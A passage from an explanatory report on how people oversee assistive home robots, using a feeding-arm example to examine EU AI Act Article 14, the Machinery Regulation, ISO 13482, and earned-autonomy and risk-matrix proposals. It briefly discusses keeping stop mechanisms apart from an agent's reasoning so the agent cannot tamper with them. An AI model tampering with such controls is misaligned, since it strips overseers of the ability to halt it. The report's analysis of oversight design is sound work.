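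Nobody seems to have measured how often people mistake a remotely steered home robot for an autonomous one. The survey couldn't measure this because its descriptions told people who was steering. A simple test would be to stop the robot at random moments during a home trial, ask the user who or what was in control, and compare the answer with the log.

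## What do laws and standards require of the supervisor?

Two European Union laws set out what a robot's supervisor must be able to see and do. The AI Act covers artificial intelligence in general, and the Machinery Regulation covers machines with moving parts. Which of them applies to Ruth's feeding arm depends largely on whether the manufacturer sells it as a medical device, a machine or a household appliance.

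### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 applies only to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. People must be able to oversee such a system effectively while it is in use, and the oversight must match the system's risks, level of autonomy and setting. The European Commission's *Article 14* reproduces these requirements in the version of 27 July 2026. The provider, usually the manufacturer, can build the necessary measures into the robot, specify them for the organisation that uses it, or both. The people assigned to oversight must be able to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate".

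| Clause | What the supervisor must be able to do | At Ruth's dinner |
|---|---|---|
| 4(a) | Understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour | Marie knows that steam can fog the camera, and can tell when it has |
| 4(b) | Stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on the system's output | She looks at Ruth before accepting the arm's advice to continue |
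| 4(c) | Interpret the output correctly | She knows that "good confidence" is a forecast about the bite and not a sign that Ruth wants it |
| 4(d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | She can feed Ruth by hand tonight, or reject a recommended level |
| 4(e) | Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | Her stop button makes the arm back away and then hold still |

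Clause 4(e) refers to a "safe state", so a button that only freezes the arm with the fork between Ruth's teeth would probably not be enough. Clause 4(d) is easier to apply to software than to a robot, because Marie can reverse a recommendation. She needs the chance to override the arm before it moves, since a swallowed bite can't be reversed.

Clause 4(b) singles out systems that give people information or recommendations for their decisions, which includes software that recommends a level of autonomy. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act concentrates on providers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of over-reliance. A paragraph in the manual could make Marie aware of over-reliance without changing the alerts that encourage it.

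Article 14 sets no response time, no limit on how many robots one person may watch, and no pass mark for any of the five abilities, and it doesn't require a timed takeover test. According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), it is still hard to define when oversight is effective, when supervisors recognise their own bias, and when they understand a system well enough.

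The article also places its duties on the provider, not on Marie. *EU AI Act human oversight*, a commentary on the law, points to Article 26(2), which requires the deployer to make sure supervisors have the competence, training, authority and support they need. A deployer is anyone who uses the system under their own authority, except people who use it privately. If a care company employs Marie, it must make sure she is trained. If she is Ruth's daughter and the family bought the arm, nobody has that duty under Article 26(2).

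Article 14 gives no special role to the person being fed, either. The five abilities belong to whoever has the task of oversight, so Ruth's "no" counts as an override under this article only if the arrangement gives her part of that task, for example through a spoken stop command. Rules on consent to care may protect her refusal anyway. But a manufacturer who designs only for Article 14 could give Marie a stop button without giving Ruth any way to stop the robot herself.

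### Which robots are high-risk, and from when

A robot's software is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by one of the EU laws listed in Annex I of the Act, and that law requires an outside body to check the product before sale. Software can also be high-risk because Annex III lists its use, in fields such as biometrics, education and employment. *ARC* points out that working near people or in healthcare is not enough by itself to make a robot's software high-risk.

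Under these tests, a wheelchair that drives itself could fall outside the high-risk rules. Powered wheelchairs usually belong to the lowest class of medical device in the EU, for which manufacturers carry out their own checks, and software that steers a device normally takes the class of that device. But Annex III covers software that recognises emotions from biometric data, so a robot that takes over when its user's face and pulse suggest frustration, like the two-armed system described earlier, could be high-risk for that reason alone.

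The manufacturer's stated purpose also affects whether medical-device law applies. *From AI-Enabled Remote Patient Monitoring Toward Agentic Robotics* (Ragusa, Guiducci and Cavallo, 2027) describes ElliQ, a companion robot for older adults that starts conversations and gives reminders. ElliQ is sold as a consumer device not intended to diagnose, treat or manage illness. A similar robot sold for managing a disease would probably be subject to that law.

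The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the compliance deadlines and the treatment of machines. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), it entered into force on 27 July 2026. High-risk uses listed in Annex III now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, and AI in products under Annex I has until 2 August 2028.

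| Kind of assistive robot | Does Article 14 apply directly? | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Medical device that an outside body must check | Yes | 2 August 2028 |
| Medical device that the manufacturer may check alone | Not on that ground | None |
| Machine that is not a medical device | No, but similar duties are due under the Machinery Regulation | The Commission must adopt them by 2 August 2028 |
| Household appliance with a radio link | Only if an outside body must check it | 2 August 2028 |
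| Any robot with a use listed in Annex III, such as recognising emotions | Usually yes | 2 December 2027 |

The third row shows the main change. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up version of the law, shows that Article 14 does not apply to products in the part of Annex I to which machinery has moved. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that the Commission must instead write the high-risk requirements into machinery law through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. Until that act exists, nobody can tell how closely its rules on oversight will follow the five clauses.

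Medical devices got no such blanket exemption, but a recital published by the Council of the EU allows the Commission to limit AI Act duties for them where existing product law protects people equally well.

### The supervisor in the Machinery Regulation

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027. It introduces the role of supervisor, defined as the person responsible for supervising mobile machines that work by themselves. The machine's supervisory function lets this person monitor it remotely, without having to watch all the time, through a device that receives information or alerts and can send a limited set of orders.

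CEMA's *The new Machinery Regulation is published*, by the association of European makers of farm machinery, summarises the idea: the robot sends information and alerts, and the supervisor can stop and restart it. Annex III of the regulation (a different annex from the one in the AI Act) goes into more detail:

- The information must give the supervisor a full and accurate view of how the machine is working, where it is moving and whether its position is safe.
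- It must alert the supervisor to unforeseen or dangerous situations, including impending ones, that need intervention.
- The supervisor may only stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and state.
- These actions are possible only while the supervisor can see the machine's surroundings, directly or through a camera, and the protective devices are working.
- If the supervisory function is not active, the machine must not operate.

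Suppose Marie uses her phone to supervise a mobile robot that carries laundry while she cooks. An alert without a picture would not be enough for her to restart the robot from the kitchen. If the phone loses its connection, the robot must stop working. A remote operator who steers the gripper towards a cup is doing more than a supervisor is allowed to do, and would need a control system that meets the rules for operators.

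These clauses apply to mobile machines, so they don't cover a feeding arm clamped to a table. The arm must still meet the regulation's general requirements if it counts as machinery.

It is not always clear whether a home robot counts as machinery, and so whether it needs a supervisory function. The regulation excludes household appliances for domestic use if EU rules on electrical or radio equipment cover them, but its definitions do not include "household appliance". A robot vacuum cleaner is plainly a household appliance, but a wheeled robot that fetches drinks, opens doors and reminds someone to eat is harder to classify.

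The regulation also excludes machines specially built for research and used temporarily in laboratories. This exclusion covers many of the robots in the studies above, but it would not clearly cover a prototype that spends a week in a user's home in Europe, as Henry Evans's robot did in the United States.

EU machinery law does not exclude medical devices. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, a device that is also machinery must meet the machinery requirements where a relevant hazard exists and those requirements are more specific than the regulation's own. A robotic wheelchair may therefore have to satisfy parts of both laws.

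Several other rules in the Machinery Regulation affect oversight, although they don't mention a supervisor. Powered machines that lift people or goods must normally use hold-to-run control, which means they move only while somebody holds the control. Automatic stops at pre-set positions may replace this control only for movements without a risk of collision. The load must not creep dangerously or fall if the power fails or the operator lets go. A robot that lifts Ruth out of bed would have to keep holding her when Marie releases the button, regardless of the next movement planned in its software.

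The instructions for an autonomous mobile machine must also describe its intended travel, working areas and danger zones. For a home robot, useful instructions would name stairs, thresholds and narrow passages, so that Marie knows where it should not go unattended. Safety-critical signalling devices on mobile machines need a means of checking that they work, and the operator must be able to notice when they have failed.

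Software changes are less well covered. An unplanned update counts as a "substantial modification" if it creates a hazard or increases a risk, and if the machine then needs certain new protective devices or measures to ensure its stability or mechanical strength. An update that lets a robot act without asking first might need none of these, so it could greatly change what Marie has to supervise and still fall outside the definition.

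### Modes and stops in ISO 13482

ISO 13482, an international standard from 2014, sets safety requirements for personal care robots. It covers mobile servant robots, robots that assist a person's movements and robots that carry people, but not robots that are medical devices. It defines three main modes: manual, in which a person controls the robot directly; semi-autonomous, in which a person intervenes in part; and autonomous, in which the robot carries out its task without direct intervention. This division is much coarser than the ten-level scales described at the start. For example, a feeding arm that waits for a yes before each bite and one that asks only once per meal would both be semi-autonomous.

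The standard also distinguishes an emergency stop from a protective stop. A person triggers the emergency stop and has to reset it deliberately before the robot can move again. A protective stop interrupts the movement for safety but keeps the program's place, so it is easier to resume. Marie needs to know which has happened, because an arm in a protective stop may be able to continue once the hazard has gone.

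*ARC* describes ISO's robot standards as covering robots' physical behaviour, such as collision forces and emergency stops, but not whether a robot recognises the limits of its authority. An arm could therefore meet strict force limits and still start a bite that Ruth had not agreed to. ISO has been drafting a successor to the 2014 standard that would cover service robots more widely. *ARC*, written in September 2026, still cites the 2014 edition.

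### A company's proposal for earned autonomy

Neither the AI Act nor the Machinery Regulation explains how a robot should move from a lower authorised level to a higher one. *ARC* (Autonomous Robotics Compliance) proposes a procedure for this. It comes from Wybe Labs, a company in Norway and the United States, and has not been peer-reviewed. The company describes the thresholds as informed proposals without empirical validation, and is collecting comments on the part about authorisation until 30 November 2026.

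Under the proposal, each permission covers one robot doing one type of task at one site. A robot could be permitted to carry laundry alone in a care home but not to help a resident stand up there, and its permission to carry laundry would not apply in Ruth's house. Evidence from a care home cannot justify the same permission in a private household, which the proposal treats as the more demanding setting.

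Autonomy runs from A0, remote steering, through A1 (assisted execution), A2 (supervised task autonomy), A3 (conditional autonomy) and A4 (limited high autonomy) to A5, for which the proposal offers no route to approval. Some features of a task or robot limit how high it can go, however well it performs:

| Feature | Highest level |
|---|---|
| Physical assistance | A2, with live supervision |
| Clinical actions and actions on the body | A1 |
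| The robot learns on site | A3 |
| The robot learns from other robots, without approval at each site | A2 |

A fork entering someone's mouth could count as physical assistance or as an action on the body, so it isn't clear whether Ruth's robotic arm could reach A2. Even at A2, Marie could not supervise from the next room by waiting for an alert. The proposal's limits on physical contact are based on a 2022 study of how older people perceive social robots. Such a study can support limits based on what people want, but it is weak evidence for what robots can do safely.

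A robot starts with provisional permission and earns a higher level through supervised work. In the proposal's main example, a robot delivers meals in a care home at A2 and hopes to reach A3. It needs:

- at least 400 supervised hours on that task at that site
- at most 0.25 interventions per 100 hours because of the robot's behaviour
- correct use of the fallback sequence in at least 98 per cent of cases
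- no unresolved incident involving a near miss, an injury or worse

At two hours a day, the 400 hours take 200 days. The measurement is still rough, because a limit of 0.25 interventions per 100 hours allows only one intervention in that time. If interventions occur at random, a robot exactly at the limit would fail about 26 per cent of the time, and one that needs help twice as often would pass about 41 per cent of the time. The 98 per cent condition has a similar weakness. With fewer than 50 uses of the fallback sequence, a single failure puts the robot below the target, while a robot that hardly ever needs the sequence can pass with almost no evidence that the sequence works.

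If a robot later fails the conditions for keeping its permission, it automatically loses one level, so a manager who sees bad figures cannot put off the change. But a drop from A3 to A2 means that somebody has to begin supervising, so it should take effect between tasks, and that person should be told before the next task starts.

The fallback sequence has five steps:

1. Secure any object the robot is holding.
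2. Announce what is happening.
3. Withdraw to a safe position.
4. Notify the responsible person.
5. Wait for a person to intervene.

This order is reasonable for a robot carrying a tray down a corridor, but not when someone is choking, because the robot must then withdraw and raise an alert first. The last step also lacks the deadline and the chain of helpers described earlier, which matters far more for someone half lifted out of bed than for a parked meal trolley.

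The response to accidents may also be too blunt. A minor injury or near miss suspends the permission, while an injury that needs treatment, or any harm to a vulnerable person, revokes it. Nearly everyone who depends on an assistive robot could count as vulnerable, so a scratched lip might be enough to revoke the permission, which would give a family that values the robot a reason not to report the injury.

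### Other ways of matching oversight to risk

The Singapore Consensus on AI safety research (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, also includes the idea that a machine should earn its autonomy. Its companion report covers software agents, which carry out multi-step tasks such as handling email, and not robots. It proposes that organisations relax approval requirements as an agent demonstrates reliability, while matching human checks to the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of each action.

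One reason is approval fatigue. People who confirm every step get used to the prompts and start approving without looking, so the check stops working. The report also cites measurements by the AI company Anthropic, in which experienced users still oversaw the agent but did so differently, approving more actions automatically and interrupting it more often.

This reasoning applies only partly to Ruth's arm. If Marie's approval is meant to catch badly speared potato, a long record of good bites is a sound reason to stop requiring it. But Ruth says yes to tell the arm she wants the bite, and no record of reliability can show whether she does.

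Bengio and colleagues also want the mechanism for stopping an agent to be separate from its reasoning, so that the agent cannot tamper with it. This suits robots too, since no one safely controls an arm whose planner must approve the command to stop it. Their call for ways to undo an agent's actions is a poor fit for robots. Physical actions are often harder to reverse than the deletion of a file, so more of the checking has to happen before the robot acts.

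*AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) starts from risk instead of a track record. It rates how much the AI's output influences a decision and how serious a wrong decision would be, each as low, medium or high. A matrix combines the two ratings into five risk levels: low, low-medium, medium, medium-high and high. Two low ratings give low risk, and each step up in either rating raises the risk by one level.

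Under the matrix, a human should be in command at high risk, with the AI only supporting that person's decision. At medium to medium-high risk, a human in the loop approves each output before anything happens. At low to medium risk, a human on the loop monitors a system that works by itself and steps in when something looks wrong. The last two ranges both include medium risk, so the matrix doesn't determine which form of oversight applies there.

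Applying the matrix to a robot can be dangerous because it accounts for the harm of a wrong action but not the harm of waiting. A wheelchair's automatic stop strongly influences what happens, and an error could be serious, so under the matrix the risk is high and a person should decide. The chair could fall down the stairs before the person responds. Kandikatla and Radeljić suggest human confirmation or command for collision avoidance in self-driving cars, although they acknowledge elsewhere that oversight can cause harmful delays in emergencies. Their worked examples are bank loans, predictions about students and patient scheduling, where a few minutes rarely matter.

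They also cite a warning about "moral crumple zones", in which clinicians and patients take the blame for failures of an AI system whose workings they could not see. Marie could be blamed in the same way if the care plan relies on her when she can't reach the arm in time.

| | *ARC* | Bengio and colleagues | Kandikatla and Radeljić |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designed for | Robots at a particular site | Software agents | AI systems in general |
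| Can a good record reduce oversight? | Yes, up to fixed limits | Yes, with riskier actions still checked | Only if it changes the risk rating |
| Numerical thresholds for doing so | Yes, but untested | None | None |

For assistive robots, fixed limits on autonomy have an advantage over a level earned purely through the robot's record, because a few hundred uneventful hours are little evidence about rare, serious accidents. The limits should differ by type of decision, though, because a single limit on the whole task of feeding someone would treat the arm's path from plate to face the same as the last few centimetres to the mouth.

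### What developers report

Rules about oversight are easier to enforce if developers describe how people control their systems. Ragusa and colleagues examined papers published between 2018 and 2026 that described 93 systems for remote patient monitoring, home assistance or robotic care. They found no governance mechanism, or too little information to tell whether there was one, in 24 systems (25.8 per cent).

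The reviewers also counted safety constraints, audit records and accountability as governance, so a paper could qualify without explaining who can stop the system. Data protection alone did not count. The share of papers that described human oversight may therefore be lower than three-quarters. The reviewers also point out that a system may have had safeguards that its paper did not describe.

| What the system does | Systems | No mechanism found, or too little information |
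|---|---|---|
| Analyses, alerts or recommends, while people act | 67 | 20 (29.9%) |
| Prepares or triggers actions under human authorisation or supervision | 14 | 1 (7.1%) |
| Acts without immediate confirmation, within set rules | 8 | 2 (25.0%) |

The remaining four systems only collected or passed on data, or made predictions. The gap was widest among systems that only advise, perhaps because their developers saw less need to describe safeguards when a person takes the final action. A poor recommendation can still mislead a supervisor, which is why Article 14(4)(b) mentions such systems in particular. The last row covers only eight systems, too few for a reliable percentage.

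Only 16 of the 93 systems in the review had a robot body, and none of those had reached sustained use in routine care. The review included robots only if they were part of a wider monitoring or care system, so it leaves out most of the wheelchairs and feeding arms described above. Seven of the 93 systems, including three robots, could prepare or take action and had been tried with real users. All seven had at least one reported governance mechanism. One of the three robots was a telepresence robot, tested in a real home, that drove itself to goals a person had set and let that person take back control.
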